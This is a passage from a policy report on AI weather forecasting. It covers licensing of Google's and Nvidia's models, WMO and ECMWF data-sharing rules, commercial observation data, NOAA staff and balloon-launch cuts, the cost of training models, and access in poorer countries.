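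Google has since relaxed at least one rule. In 2025, the restrictions on a forecast ended 48 hours after the time it was for, and the data then came under CC BY 4.0. That period is now one hour. The change helps researchers who score old forecasts but makes no difference to forecasters, because a forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow remains restricted until 4 p.m. tomorrow.

Google also rents out WeatherNext 2 on its cloud service, under different terms from those for the downloaded weights. Cloud customers may not use the model or its forecasts to develop a similar or competing product. A national weather service that wanted to train its own model on WeatherNext 2's output would therefore do better to download the weights, because their licence, CC BY 4.0, contains no such ban.

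### Changes of version and limits on inspection

Users of a closed model have to accept a new version when the owner stops running the old one. Google ended its live GraphCast and GenCast forecasts on 29 July 2026. It had announced the plan before 11 May, originally for 15 July, so users had at least 11 weeks to prepare, which is reasonable for rewriting software. But the replacement at the time was WeatherNext 2, which Google had warned might become less accurate after ECMWF's upgrade. WeatherNext 3, which didn't have this problem, came about five weeks later.

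Even an improved model can break the programs that depend on its feed. The air temperature near the ground is named "2m_temperature" in WeatherNext 2's data and "temperature_2m" in WeatherNext 3's. Google publishes a list of such changes, and correcting a name takes minutes. It takes much longer to recheck a warning system against a model with a different grid, different errors and a new source of rainfall data. An agency that has its own copy of the model's weights can do this work after the hurricane season, but one that relies on a feed has to finish by the date the supplier sets.

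Google discloses several of WeatherNext 3's faults in *Benefits and limitations*. Individual forecasts can show hexagonal patterns in the rain, caused by the model's internal mesh. Temperatures can also jump at the boundaries between six-hour steps, and a single ensemble member may be slightly too warm or too cold over the whole globe. Averaging the ensemble reduces most of these errors. Users can look for them in the output, but they can't trace the cause or retrain the model to remove them.

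Testing is also harder, because users of WeatherNext 3 can check only the past forecasts that Google supplies, which at first covered 2026, with 2024 and 2025 to follow. They can't run the model on a flood from 2021 or see what it would do if a satellite failed. Google trained the production model on data up to the end of June 2026, so only forecasts for later weather test it fairly. A weather service that wanted to judge the model on the worst storms in its area might have to wait years for enough of them.

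### If a company ended support tomorrow

Suppose a company shuts down its forecast feed, takes down its download page and stops answering questions. Three national weather services use its model. One receives only the forecasts, another has the weights under a non-commercial licence, and the third has the weights under CC BY 4.0, together with the training code.

The service with only the forecasts has the most urgent problem. The last forecast it received may extend 15 days ahead, but it gets older by the hour. Google DeepMind reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If the service had been using a model with that advantage, after about a day its last forecast would be no better than a new one from those earlier models. The service would then need another source. AIFS is free and already running, so a service that had prepared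 could switch to it the same day and lose only the difference in accuracy between the two models. A service that had built all its software around the company's feed would first have to adapt and test that software.

The next morning, the other two services would download the current analysis and run their copies of the model as usual. The one with the non-commercial licence still couldn't use the model for forecasts it sells, as before. Both licences allow fine-tuning.

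If ECMWF's next system upgrade made the two services' forecasts worse, the one with the training code could begin fine-tuning as soon as it had enough new data. The other would first have to write its own training software, or use an open toolkit such as Anemoi to build a replacement. If neither had AI specialists or access to enough chips, the training code would make no difference, and both would have to keep using an ageing model or rely on someone else's forecasts.

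For public warnings, the right to sell forecasts matters less than having a copy of the weights and people who can retrain them. A national service can reduce its risk cheaply by downloading the weights while they are available, storing them with the software needed to run them, and testing the whole system before it has to rely on it. A service that uses a closed model can't download the weights, but it can run AIFS alongside the company's forecasts so that it is ready to switch.

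### Reasons for keeping models closed or opening them

Google has commercial reasons to keep its newest model closed. Google Cloud (2025) markets WeatherNext to energy companies, retailers and manufacturers, and WeatherNext 3 supplies forecasts for Google's search engine, maps and AI assistant. If Google published the weights, a competitor could offer the same forecasts without paying to develop the model.

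Closed models also have advantages for some users. On its *WeatherNext 3* page, Google DeepMind promises access to forecasts without the need to set up a model. For a small weather service without AI chips or the staff to run them, a finished forecast is more useful than model weights. An owner that runs the only copy can also correct a fault for everyone at once, while some users of an openly released model may keep running an old version for years without knowing about its faults.

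Companies also have reasons to open their models. Google DeepMind says it released WeatherNext 2 and the cyclone model so that weather agencies and researchers could build on them. Julian Green, chief executive of the weather company Brightband, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that open models are easier for others to compare and improve. Brightband runs Nvidia's Earth-2 Medium Range model every day. Nvidia's Mike Pritchard argued that central forecasting services suit some customers, but that for countries "sovereignty matters". Openness also suits Nvidia's business, because the company sells the chips that national services would use to run the models.

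Nvidia's release covers more of the forecasting process than Google's. It includes a 15-day forecasting model, a model that predicts storms up to six hours ahead from satellite images, and a model that takes minutes to make an analysis from observations. The Next Platform reports that the Israel Meteorological Service already uses CorrDiff, an Earth-2 model that adds local detail to coarser forecasts. If the analysis model proves reliable in daily use, an agency could run more of the process itself and rely less on ECMWF's or NOAA's analyses, though it would still need other countries' observations.

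Critics of relying on open releases can object that such releases only postpone the dependence. Google released WeatherNext 2's weights ten months after putting the model into operation, and a better closed model followed within a month. If Google keeps to this pattern, agencies that run its open models will always be at least one version behind. They may then take the closed forecasts as well, and gradually come to base their warnings on them. Google could also stop releasing weights, since none of its licences obliges it to publish the next model.

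An older model remains useful after a better one appears, as GraphCast's results on weather several years after its training data showed. Upgrades to the analysis are a more immediate problem. An agency with training software and specialists can adapt its copy of the model to them, and an agency without these can use AIFS instead. How much the public loses by being a version behind therefore depends on the gap between Google's newest model and AIFS. A national service can treat the closed forecasts as a useful extra while that gap is small, but forecasters will find the closed model hard to ignore if the gap becomes large, whatever the terms allow Google to do.

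## Data-sharing rules and private observations

A weather service that keeps its own copy of WeatherNext 2 still needs a new analysis for every forecast, and that analysis requires observations from around the globe. Governments exchange observations under rules they agreed at the WMO, and centres such as ECMWF publish their analyses under terms they set themselves. Companies can use most of this public data if they credit the source, but the observations that companies collect and sell often carry restrictions.

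### What the WMO rules require

A five-day forecast for France depends on today's weather over the Atlantic and North America, so every weather service needs other countries' observations. By the early 1990s several European services were selling data, and they objected when companies resold observations that governments had exchanged for free. WMO members settled the dispute in 1995 with Resolution 40, which divided data into two classes. In October 2021 they replaced it with the Unified Data Policy, which renamed the classes and extended them from weather to oceans, rivers, ice and other parts of the Earth system.

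| Policy | Class of data | Members' duty | Conditions a member may set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 40 (1995) | Essential | "Shall" provide | None |
| Resolution 40 (1995) | Additional | "Should" provide | Limits on commercial re-export |
| Unified Data Policy (2021) | Core | "Shall" provide | None |
| Unified Data Policy (2021) | Recommended | "Should" provide | Limits on use |

Under Resolution 40, essential data included six-hourly reports from the main surface stations, balloon soundings, ship and aircraft reports, and severe weather warnings. The 2021 policy requires members to provide core data "free and unrestricted", which it defines as available for use, re-use and sharing without charge or conditions. Companies can therefore use core data to train commercial AI models.

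Core data include the output of the Global Basic Observing Network, a minimum set of stations that members have had to provide since January 2023. Surface stations must be no more than 200 kilometres apart and report hourly, and balloon stations must be no more than 500 kilometres apart and launch twice a day. A country of one million square kilometres therefore needs about 25 surface stations (1,000,000 ÷ 200²) and four balloon stations (1,000,000 ÷ 500²). A UN fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, helps the poorest countries and small island states pay for their stations.

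These rules bind the WMO's 193 member states and territories only loosely. The WMO's convention requires members to "do their utmost" to carry out such decisions and to explain why if they find one impracticable, but there is no penalty for failing to comply. The rules don't bind companies, because companies are not members. The WMO encourages them to share their own data, but a company that builds a profitable model from core data is not required to give anything back to the countries that collected the data.

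The texts of the policies don't show whether members comply. Shalev, Rasp and colleagues (2026), in *PARDIG*, cite research showing that only 13.4 percent of the world's land meets the WMO's requirements for monitoring annual precipitation, with severe gaps in developing regions and at high latitudes. That figure does not measure compliance, because a blank area on a map of rain gauges may have no gauges, or it may have gauges whose readings a ministry does not share. Outsiders often can't tell which is the case, although the first problem calls for money and the second for pressure on the government concerned.

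### ECMWF's open data

ECMWF used to charge companies for most of its real-time forecasts. It began giving away a low-resolution subset in 2022, and in October 2025 it placed its whole real-time catalogue under CC BY 4.0, which also covers ERA5. The licence lets a company train a model on ERA5, start its daily forecasts from ECMWF's analysis, sell the results and keep the weights secret.

The only obligation in return is to credit the source. Google's paper on its rainfall dataset, PARDIG, includes a typical credit, which names ECMWF as the copyright holder, gives the licence, states that Google changed the grid and used only part of the data, and repeats ECMWF's disclaimer of liability for errors.

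Like Google, small national services and startups gain from this. ECMWF's AI forecasts were already public before the wider opening (Lang et al., 2024), and free analyses let any service run a downloaded model. ECMWF's free download service carries forecasts on a 0.25-degree grid. The full-resolution data is also free to license, but ECMWF charges for delivering it in real time. WeatherNext 3 takes in surface data on a 0.1-degree grid, which has about six times as many points as the 0.25-degree grid. A large company can more easily afford to receive and process that volume than a small weather service, even though both have the same legal right to it.

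Weather agencies that relied on data sales lose income when they have to share their data for free. Since June 2024, an EU regulation has required member states to publish weather observations and model data free of charge. The underlying directive allowed exemptions of up to two years for bodies that had to generate revenue to cover a substantial part of their costs. If a government does not replace the lost revenue, its weather service has less to spend on stations and computing, and the companies that benefit from the free data have no duty to make up the difference.

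The case for charging is still weak. Taxpayers have already paid for the data, another copy costs almost nothing, and fees kept out the small users who had the fewest alternatives. ECMWF's old fee, for instance, was an obstacle to anyone who wanted to run GraphCast in real time. The harm from open data comes from governments that rely on sales income instead of budget funding and then fail to replace that income when the fees end.

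The open licence also protects access to the archive better than access to new data. Users who already have ERA5 may keep using it, but the licence does not require ECMWF to publish future analyses, and public bodies have cut off data before. In this respect, Google depends on ECMWF much as a weather service that uses WeatherNext 3 depends on Google.

### Observations that NOAA buys

Martin and Lin name the four US companies that supply NOAA with upper-air or global observations. WindBorne flies long-lasting balloons, which take direct measurements of the air over oceans and other places with no launch site. Climavision runs ground radars. Tomorrow.io has satellites with microwave sounders, which detect faint radiation from the air and its moisture. Spire's small satellites use radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites such as GPS.

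The bending depends on a property of the air called refractivity:

N = 77.6 × P ÷ T + 373,000 × e ÷ T²

P is the air pressure and e the water vapour pressure, both in hectopascals, and T is the temperature in kelvins. High in the atmosphere there is so little water vapour that the second term is close to zero, and N gives a very accurate temperature. Nearer the ground, warm moist air and cooler dry air can give the same N, so meteorologists need an independent estimate to separate temperature from humidity, usually from a public agency's short-range forecast. Spire's measurements are therefore most useful to someone who already has a global forecasting system, which helps explain why the natural buyer has been a government.

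NOAA usually buys a trial batch of a new kind of data, tests whether it improves forecasts, and then contracts for a regular supply. It awarded its first contracts for operational radio occultation data in November 2020, to Spire and a rival, GeoOptics. The head meteorologist of a private observing company told Martin and Lin that new satellite sensors need independent testing as much as AI models do, and wanted an "underwriter's lab" for both.

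NOAA buys a licence to use the data and pays extra for the right to share them. Suppose five countries' weather services would each pay $2 million a year for a company's soundings. If the first buyer may publish them immediately, the other four have no reason to pay. The company would therefore want up to $10 million for a licence that allows immediate publication, compared with $2 million for one that prohibits sharing. A licence can also allow publication after a delay. A day-old sounding is still useful for research and for training models, but it is of little use for today's forecast.

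Data that a public agency buys can therefore stay out of the free exchange. This is a greater risk if purchases replace government stations. When a country shares a balloon sounding as core data, every weather service in the world receives it. If that country closes the station and buys similar soundings under a closed licence, its own forecasts may be no worse, but its neighbours lose an observation they used to get for free. This possibility deserves attention because the United States has recently launched fewer balloons.

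How much other countries lose from closed licences is unknown. The usual way to value an observation is to run the same forecasts with and without it and compare the errors. Only the company and its customers can do this for data that nobody else has received, and both may have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

### "One customer per country"

The chief executive of a private weather company told Martin and Lin that the trouble with selling observations to governments is that "you basically have one customer per country". With a single buyer, a company has little power over the price and no obvious replacement if that buyer's budget is cut. AI might make technology firms and startups possible customers too, if it lets them turn observations into forecasts without a public agency's supercomputer.

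Several of Martin and Lin's interviewees expected demand for data to grow. The head of an AI weather startup predicted data would soon matter more than better algorithms, and an employee of a data-aggregation company had noticed more interest from "AI, machine learning kind of people". A machine-learning researcher at another startup thought AI could make better use of readings near the ground, such as wind measurements from turbines. Physics-based global models gain little from these readings because hills, buildings and friction make them so local.

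WeatherNext 3 is a good test of these expectations because Google could afford to buy almost any observations it wanted. Rasp and colleagues report that the satellite images used to train it came from government satellites. The surface readings came through public archives from about 5,000 airport stations, roughly 15,000 stations in regional networks, and ships and buoys. Their list of training data includes none of the four companies' balloon, radar or satellite products. Google got rain-gauge readings from a private firm, Synoptic Data, but used them only to check the forecasts.

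The surface readings were valuable, which partly supports the startup researcher's view. At stations whose data the model had never received, they helped make errors in short-range temperature forecasts up to 30 percent smaller than WeatherNext 2's. But the improvement was in forecasts of local temperature and humidity, and Google achieved it with data that were already public.

The companies that collect observations may make more money by using their data themselves. WindBorne now has its own AI weather model, WeatherMesh, which Rasp and colleagues cite among the systems that use AI to turn observations into an analysis. Researchers have also used data from Tomorrow.io's microwave sounders in a neural network that estimates rainfall. Cheap AI models may help these companies compete with NOAA's free forecasts better than they could in the 2010s, although the free forecasts have also improved.

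The claim still seems broadly right for companies that sell upper-air observations. AI developers show signs of interest, but there is little public evidence of large purchases, and some interviewees recalled similar excitement about aircraft data and radio occultation in earlier decades. A successful forecasting business would matter more to the public than a new group of buyers, because a company that profits from better forecasts than NOAA's has a reason to keep its best observations to itself or charge NOAA more for them.

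### Forecasts straight from observations

Direct-from-observations models are an attempt to do without an agency's analysis. In Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, a team led from the University of Cambridge presented an early example called Aardvark. It makes a forecast as follows:

1. An encoder takes in observations from the previous 1 to 24 hours. They come from weather stations, ships, balloons and four main kinds of satellite data. It estimates the present state of the atmosphere from these alone, without the earlier forecast that data assimilation uses to fill the gaps.
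2. A second network, the processor, predicts the state 24 hours later.
3. The program feeds that prediction back into the processor to get the next day, and repeats this for up to ten days.
4. A decoder converts the result into forecasts of temperature and wind speed at individual weather stations.

Aardvark runs without any agency's analysis, but its training relied on one, ERA5. Many satellite instruments have worked for only a few years, too short a record for training a global model from scratch. The team therefore trained the encoder to reproduce ERA5 from raw observations and the processor to predict one ERA5 state from another. They then fine-tuned the processor on the encoder's estimates so that it would learn to handle the errors in them.

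In tests on 2018 weather, Aardvark used about 8 percent of the observations available to physics-based systems and roughly a thousandth of the computing. Its forecasts of temperature near the ground had smaller errors than NOAA's GFS at every lead time. Its forecasts of the 500 hPa height had larger errors than both the GFS and ECMWF's model until day eight. Its grid spacing of about 160 kilometres is too coarse to show most storms in any detail. The tests somewhat favoured Aardvark because the team scored every model against ERA5, the dataset Aardvark was trained to reproduce.

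*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that its team could not reproduce Aardvark's published scores for individual stations. The Aardvark team had released the weights of the fully fine-tuned version for only one lead time, and these did not give the published figures. This finding does not concern Aardvark's global scores, but it shows that a partial release of weights may not be enough to check a claim.

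According to the same paper, satellite data make up 696 of the 734 gigabytes in Aardvark's observation archive, or 95 percent, while balloon soundings account for only 4 gigabytes. Public agencies paid for the satellite instruments. Volume is a poor guide to value, since one accurate sounding may be more useful than thousands of overlapping satellite readings. But a model like Aardvark clearly could not cover the globe without the satellites.

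ECMWF has gone further in removing the analysis, by building models that learn to predict future observations instead of a gridded state. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) examines the first of these, GraphDOP, and AIFS-DOP followed in 2026. If a satellite is due to pass over Spain tomorrow, the model predicts what its instruments will record, and developers train the model by comparing that prediction with the actual readings. Observations therefore serve as both the input and the training target, so training needs no reanalysis. Rasp and colleagues call results in this field promising but note that most such global models are either not in operation or coarser than physics-based ones.

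### How WeatherNext 3 uses live satellite data

WeatherNext 3 still uses ECMWF's global analysis but adds newer observations. ECMWF produces an analysis only every six hours. Each one includes observations made up to three hours after its nominal time and takes about three more hours to produce and publish, so the newest one available is always between six and twelve hours old. Images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, reach Google within about an hour.

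Suppose the model starts a forecast at 14:00 UTC. The latest ECMWF analysis is for 06:00, so Google takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, which describes the atmosphere at 08:00. It combines this with hourly satellite images up to 13:00, which the network uses to adjust its forecast for changes in clouds and moisture since then. The hourly updates give the model's rain forecasts two to three more hours of useful lead time, which could matter for a fast-growing thunderstorm.

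The hourly forecasts rely on ECMWF's physics-based model as well as its analysis, because ECMWF's short forecasts fill the hours between analyses. If ECMWF stopped publishing these forecasts, Google would have to use another centre's data or redesign the model. The satellites are also public and belong to the American GOES, European Meteosat and Japanese Himawari series.

Training the model on weather station data also badly biased its predictions in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues corrected this by adding 2,000 imaginary stations an hour at random locations and filling in their readings from ERA5 or ECMWF's data. Even with its resources, Google still relied on a public physics-based system where nobody was measuring the weather.

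Rasp and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3 with the newest version of ECMWF's AI ensemble, using live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. For the upper atmosphere, the average error of Google's model was about 10 percent smaller in the first week. The team equates a 5 percent improvement over WeatherNext 2 with about six hours of lead time, so a 10 percent improvement may equal roughly half a day. This is the best available estimate of how much accuracy a service would lose by switching from Google's newest general forecasts to the free public ones. The estimate is rough because Google's own team ran the test, it covered only six weeks, and the two models had slightly different reference data.

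A weather service or company that switched to a model that forecasts directly from observations would still need satellites, which cost far more than a neural network. It would also need someone to collect the readings and reject the faulty ones within minutes.

### What Google has given back

On 13 November 2026 Google released two datasets it had built for its own models. Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) presents them as open foundations for Earth science. SatWeave combines images from the GOES, Meteosat and Himawari satellites into one global mosaic with 17 visible and infrared channels. Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues had already used the mosaic to predict rain a few hours ahead, particularly for storm-prone countries in the Global South, in *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025). The images were already public, but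 combining data from satellites with different instruments takes considerable work, which other developers can now skip.

PARDIG estimates rainfall everywhere on Earth every 15 minutes on a 0.1-degree grid. The most accurate global measurements come from a radar on a satellite run by NASA and Japan's space agency, but the radar scans a strip only 245 kilometres wide and returns to the same place once every few days. Shalev and colleagues trained a network to predict the radar's readings from satellite images and ECMWF data. Because these inputs cover the whole globe, the network can estimate what the radar would have measured in places it did not pass over.

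The team checked the estimates against ground radars in the United States, Europe and Japan and against more than 36,000 rain gauges, none of which the network had used in training. PARDIG was more accurate overall than ERA5 and NASA's widely used rainfall product, IMERG, especially for heavy rain. During the Texas floods of July 2025, PARDIG scored 0.29 on the critical success index for rain of at least 15 millimetres an hour, compared with 0.08 for IMERG. PARDIG was sometimes less accurate than IMERG at high mountain sites, and its estimates near the poles are uncertain because the radar never passes over the poles.

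Both versions of PARDIG (2016 to the present and 1999 to 2023) are under CC BY 4.0, so national weather services and Google's competitors may train their own models on them. Google is sharing a valuable ingredient of its best model. When WeatherNext 3 learned from an early version of PARDIG rather than from IMERG, its six-hour rain forecasts had errors about 15 percent smaller, as scored against US radar.

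But the release adds no new observations. Public agencies supplied the radar readings, satellite images and ECMWF data, and no rule required Google to share anything in return. Google also provides PARDIG "as-is" and calls it experimental. New estimates appear two to eight hours after the weather they describe, depending partly on when ECMWF's data arrive. The live service would fail if either Google or ECMWF stopped contributing to it.

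The dataset could therefore create a small new dependence. The most accurate version of IMERG, which NASA corrects with rain-gauge data, went only as far as September 2025 while the agency moved to a new release, so users who need recent rainfall may find PARDIG more convenient. A flood-forecasting service that switched to PARDIG could keep the archive permanently, but it would be wise to keep receiving NASA's faster, less accurate estimates of current rainfall as well.

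## Staff, budgets and computing in national services

Open weights and free data help a weather service only if it has the staff and computers to use them. Retraining a model takes far more of both than running a downloaded copy. To check a model, a service also needs forecasters who know how earlier models went wrong and enough local observations to compare with the model's forecasts.

### Staff losses in the United States

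NOAA had 12,441 employees at the end of 2024 and 9,984 at the end of 2025, a fall of almost 20 percent, according to *Federal Workforce* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. During the year 2,526 people left, which implies that only about 70 joined. The number of employees on probation, a status that covers recent hires and newly promoted managers, fell by more than half. Less than a fifth of the departures came through the deferred resignation program, a government-wide buyout scheme, and many other employees retired voluntarily, according to APS News (2026).

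The National Weather Service lost about 564 of its 4,369 employees, or 13 percent, between January and April 2025, according to a Commerce Department report cited in EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). The employees' union counted 566 departures, compared with about 600 over an earlier 15-year period. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House committee in June 2025 that fewer than 130 people had taken early retirement. Senator Cantwell's office compiled these figures. They don't necessarily conflict, because Lutnick was talking about meteorologists who retired early, while the union counted everyone who left.

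Some forecast offices could no longer stay open around the clock. The National Weather Service moved staff temporarily, offered to reassign 155 employees and got permission to hire up to 450 people. After the 2025 hurricane season, UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's outreach service, reported that the Service had filled only about 80 of those posts. *Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed* (Dance, Jones and Graff, 2026) reports that the Service hired more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in the six months to early May 2026.

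Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins*, reported that the total stood at about 274 in June and that the agency hoped to add around 150 more by the end of September. The agency was still more than 300 people short of its size at the start of 2025, and would remain at least 150 short even if it met its target and nobody else left.

The new staff also have less experience. Most of the open posts were entry-level, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. Many of those who left, including engineers and technicians who maintained the radars, had worked there for decades. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025 after 35 years, told Harvey that he worried about who would train the next generation. The loss of experience probably matters most for checking AI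 forecasts. A recent graduate may know more about neural networks than a retiring forecaster, but is less likely to recognise when a plausible forecast is wrong for a particular stretch of coast.

Staff shortages began long before the cuts. In an earlier review, GAO found that vacancy rates in the Service's field offices had more than doubled since 2010. Vacancies often lasted for months, and the remaining staff worked extra shifts to cover them.

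### Fewer balloons

The shortages also reduced the observations that every model needs. Weather services around the world launch balloons at the same two times each day so that the readings describe the atmosphere at one moment. *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (Pillion, 2025) reports that NOAA cut launches at some sites in March 2025 because it lacked the staff. Most offices later returned to two flights a day, but some kept missing launches and others launched their balloons later in the day.

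For months, the 12:00 UTC map of weather balloon readings had large gaps from the Great Plains westward. Gerard (2026) compared the daily maps in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* and found that the gaps closed on 1 November 2026, after the National Weather Service ordered its sites back to the international schedule. CBS News also reported the order in *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches*. As far as Gerard knew, Alaska still had serious gaps, which can affect forecasts for the rest of North America because weather systems move from there, particularly in winter.

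The harm caused by the missing balloons is hard to determine. On 13 April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, and one hit the town of Ottawa, Kansas. The local office's forecast that afternoon had given no chance of tornadoes. Several balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning, which could have contributed to the error, according to Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*. But forecasters also missed tornadoes when all the balloons were launched.

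Gerard found in his own analysis that NOAA's global model became less accurate between 2024 and 2025, while the agency says there is no evidence that its models have degraded. As of June 2026, the agency had not studied the changed launch times in detail. Gerard wrote in November that the evidence on the models was mixed, but he was more certain that the gaps had reduced forecasters' confidence in their analyses.

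Staff shortages at national services can also affect company models. Google's WeatherNext 3 starts from an ECMWF analysis, which uses balloon readings from the United States and other countries, so a vacancy in a Kansas forecast office that leads to missed balloon launches can slightly worsen Google's forecasts. A government that cut balloon funding because AI forecasts had improved would weaken those forecasts.

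The floods that killed many people in central Texas in July 2025 are also poor evidence about the effects of staffing. A federal watchdog found significant vacancies in the office responsible for warnings there, Scripps News reported, but staff said these had not affected their response. Staff have an interest in defending their own work, but vacancies alone do not easily explain why the office gave one community a timely warning and another, just downstream, dangerously little notice on the same night.

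### Money and computing for NOAA

The White House asked Congress for about $4.54 billion for NOAA in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That is 26 percent less than the $6.17 billion enacted for 2026, according to EconoTimes. A temporary law keeps spending at the 2026 rate until 11 December.

The request does not reliably predict what NOAA will receive. In January 2026 Congress rejected many of the cuts the White House had proposed for that year. It gave the National Weather Service $1.45 billion, including an extra $10 million to staff local offices, according to Govly's *Oversight Hearing* (2026). Assuming an employee costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, $10 million pays for about 67 people, roughly a ninth of the 600 who left. The Service's director, Ken Graham, said that month that the agency could not afford to do everything, and *NWS chief warns of a 'bumpy' budget ahead*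 (Harvey, 2026) reported that it could fill only some of the lost posts.

Proposed cuts can do damage even when Congress rejects them. Specialists deciding whether to stay at NOAA have to consider whether their jobs will exist in two years, and a company can offer more certainty. Research is especially vulnerable because cutting it doesn't immediately worsen forecasts. Brookings' *How politics is weakening America’s weather service* (2025) supports modernising the agency with AI but argues that the cuts also undermined the research needed to do so. NOAA's AI work depends on that research, and one of the agency's laboratories developed HRRRCast, its fine-scale regional AI model.

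NOAA is also considering moving more of its computing to the cloud. This could give forecasters more flexibility, but as of October 2026 the agency was still working out how to make the transition, according to *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026). Renting suits AI training because an agency may need hundreds of chips for a few weeks and then very few for months. Daily forecasts, however, need the same amount of computing every six hours. If NOAA ran them in the cloud, a price rise or an outage at one company could affect its physics-based and AI models at the same time.

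### What it costs to train a model

The published training times of the first leading models give a rough estimate of what a national service would have to spend. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The last column uses an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour for every type of chip.

| Model | Chips | Training time | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
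| FourCastNet | 64 Nvidia A100s | 16 hours | about 1,000 | $3,000 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPUs | 4 weeks | about 21,500 | $65,000 |
| Pangu-Weather | 192 Nvidia V100s | 15 days for each of 4 networks | about 276,000 | $830,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a V100 is older and slower than an A100. The figures also cover only the final training run, but developers try many designs first, and newer ensembles may need far more computing. Even so, the equivalent of 20 full Pangu-Weather runs would cost about $17 million, or just over 1 percent of the National Weather Service's 2026 budget.

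Large services therefore find skilled people harder to get than chips. *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from the WMO, ECMWF and national services, distinguishes two levels of skill. A service that runs a finished model needs staff who can install it and interpret its output. A service that develops its own also needs experts in AI, software design, clusters of chips and the storage of very large datasets. Jean and colleagues warn that services trying to develop their own models will increasingly compete with big technology companies for staff.

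The Hurricane Center has already lost one of its key AI experts to the private sector. Wallace Hogsett led its adoption of AI forecast models, according to Lowry, then left to launch HurriLab in June 2026, at the start of the Center's second season with Google's model. The public still benefits from some of his knowledge, since HurriLab's scores for Hurricane Isaias helped outsiders compare the AI ensembles. But HurriLab can choose what to publish, and the Center's forecasters no longer have Hogsett as a colleague to ask whether to trust a sudden shift in Google's track.

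One departure doesn't establish a trend, and GAO's figures can't show how many modellers joined AI companies and how many simply retired. They sort departures into resignations, retirements, terminations and transfers to other agencies, but don't record where people who left government went next.

### Sharing the work in Europe

European services reduce the need for specialists by pooling them. To use illustrative figures, suppose that adapting a model to a new analysis system takes four specialists six months. If ECMWF and the 17 national services in its AI project each did this alone, they would need 72 specialists. Together they might need four, plus a few in each country to adapt the result to local conditions. When ECMWF retrained AIFS for its May 2026 upgrade, one team did the work and every service that uses the model got the new weights.

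Europe also owns much of the computing. Destination Earth, an EU programme that simulates weather and climate in fine detail, runs on public supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, according to an essay published by CEPA, a think tank. American companies dominate the market for the advanced chips and cloud services behind modern forecasting, according to the same essay. Public supercomputers protect their users against changes in a cloud company's terms. They offer less protection against a chip shortage, although the effects would take years to appear because machines already installed would keep working.

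If pooling concentrates most of the experts at ECMWF or in a few large services, the smaller members depend on those institutions much as they might depend on a company. The smaller members have more influence over ECMWF, which its member states govern, than they would over Google. But a small service that has never trained a model may still struggle to judge one, whoever supplies it.

### Poorer countries

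AI might let countries that could never afford a supercomputer run their own global or regional model for the first time. Jean and colleagues call this a chance to leapfrog. The WMO is testing the idea with Forecast-in-a-Box, a demonstration system built around Norway's Bris model, which covers the globe and adds detail over a chosen region. The system is meant particularly for the least developed countries and small island states. In East Africa, the University of Oxford, the World Food Programme, the regional climate centre ICPAC, ECMWF and Google have worked with aid agencies on AI rainfall forecasts that need no supercomputer.

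These projects show that a poor country can get locally useful forecasts without paying for a physics-based model of its own. They are weaker evidence that it can do so independently, because Oxford, ECMWF and Google all have far more resources than most of the services they are helping. If the outside experts left, local staff might be able to run the model but not repair it.

In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) dispute the common claim that AI is making weather forecasting more democratic. They point out that a few technology companies and public centres, mostly in rich countries and East Asia, develop nearly all the leading models. Only 32 countries host the very large AI data centres they consider necessary for reliable cloud services. Other countries risk becoming consumers of models they can't inspect, control or adapt.

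The 32 countries are better evidence about training a model than about running one. A small service could run the single-forecast version of AIFS on one graphics processor in its own building. A service without a data centre nearby can also rent chips abroad, but it then needs a dependable internet connection and must accept a foreign company's terms. Training a global model from scratch is much harder with either arrangement.

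Forecasts are also less accurate in poor countries. Mozaffari and colleagues cite Linsenmeier and Shrader's finding that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries are more accurate than one-day forecasts in poor ones. AI may widen the gap. Mozaffari and colleagues also cite evidence that AIFS improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts overall, but that the gains were larger in wealthier and more densely populated regions.

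Part of the problem is ERA5, which is less reliable where there are few observations. Neural networks trained on it learn its errors. Researchers have found systematic temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands, and reanalyses show a drying trend in parts of the Amazon that does not appear in observational records. Testing against ERA5 hides such errors, because a model that has learned the wrong temperature will score well against a record with the same error.

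Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that training favours rich regions because a network reduces its errors mainly where data are dense. This is doubtful for models trained on ERA5, which has a value at every grid point. GraphCast's loss weights each point by its area, so a square kilometre of the Congo counts for as much as a square kilometre of France. Training may still favour the mid-latitudes, because temperature and pressure vary more from day to day there than in the tropics. This produces larger squared errors, which count for more in training. A service that could retrain the model could change the weighting or add its own station readings.

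Poorer national weather services need observations and trained staff at least as much as they need computer chips. A country with few weather stations can run a downloaded model every day and have little idea how often it is wrong.

### Cheaper capacity or lost skills

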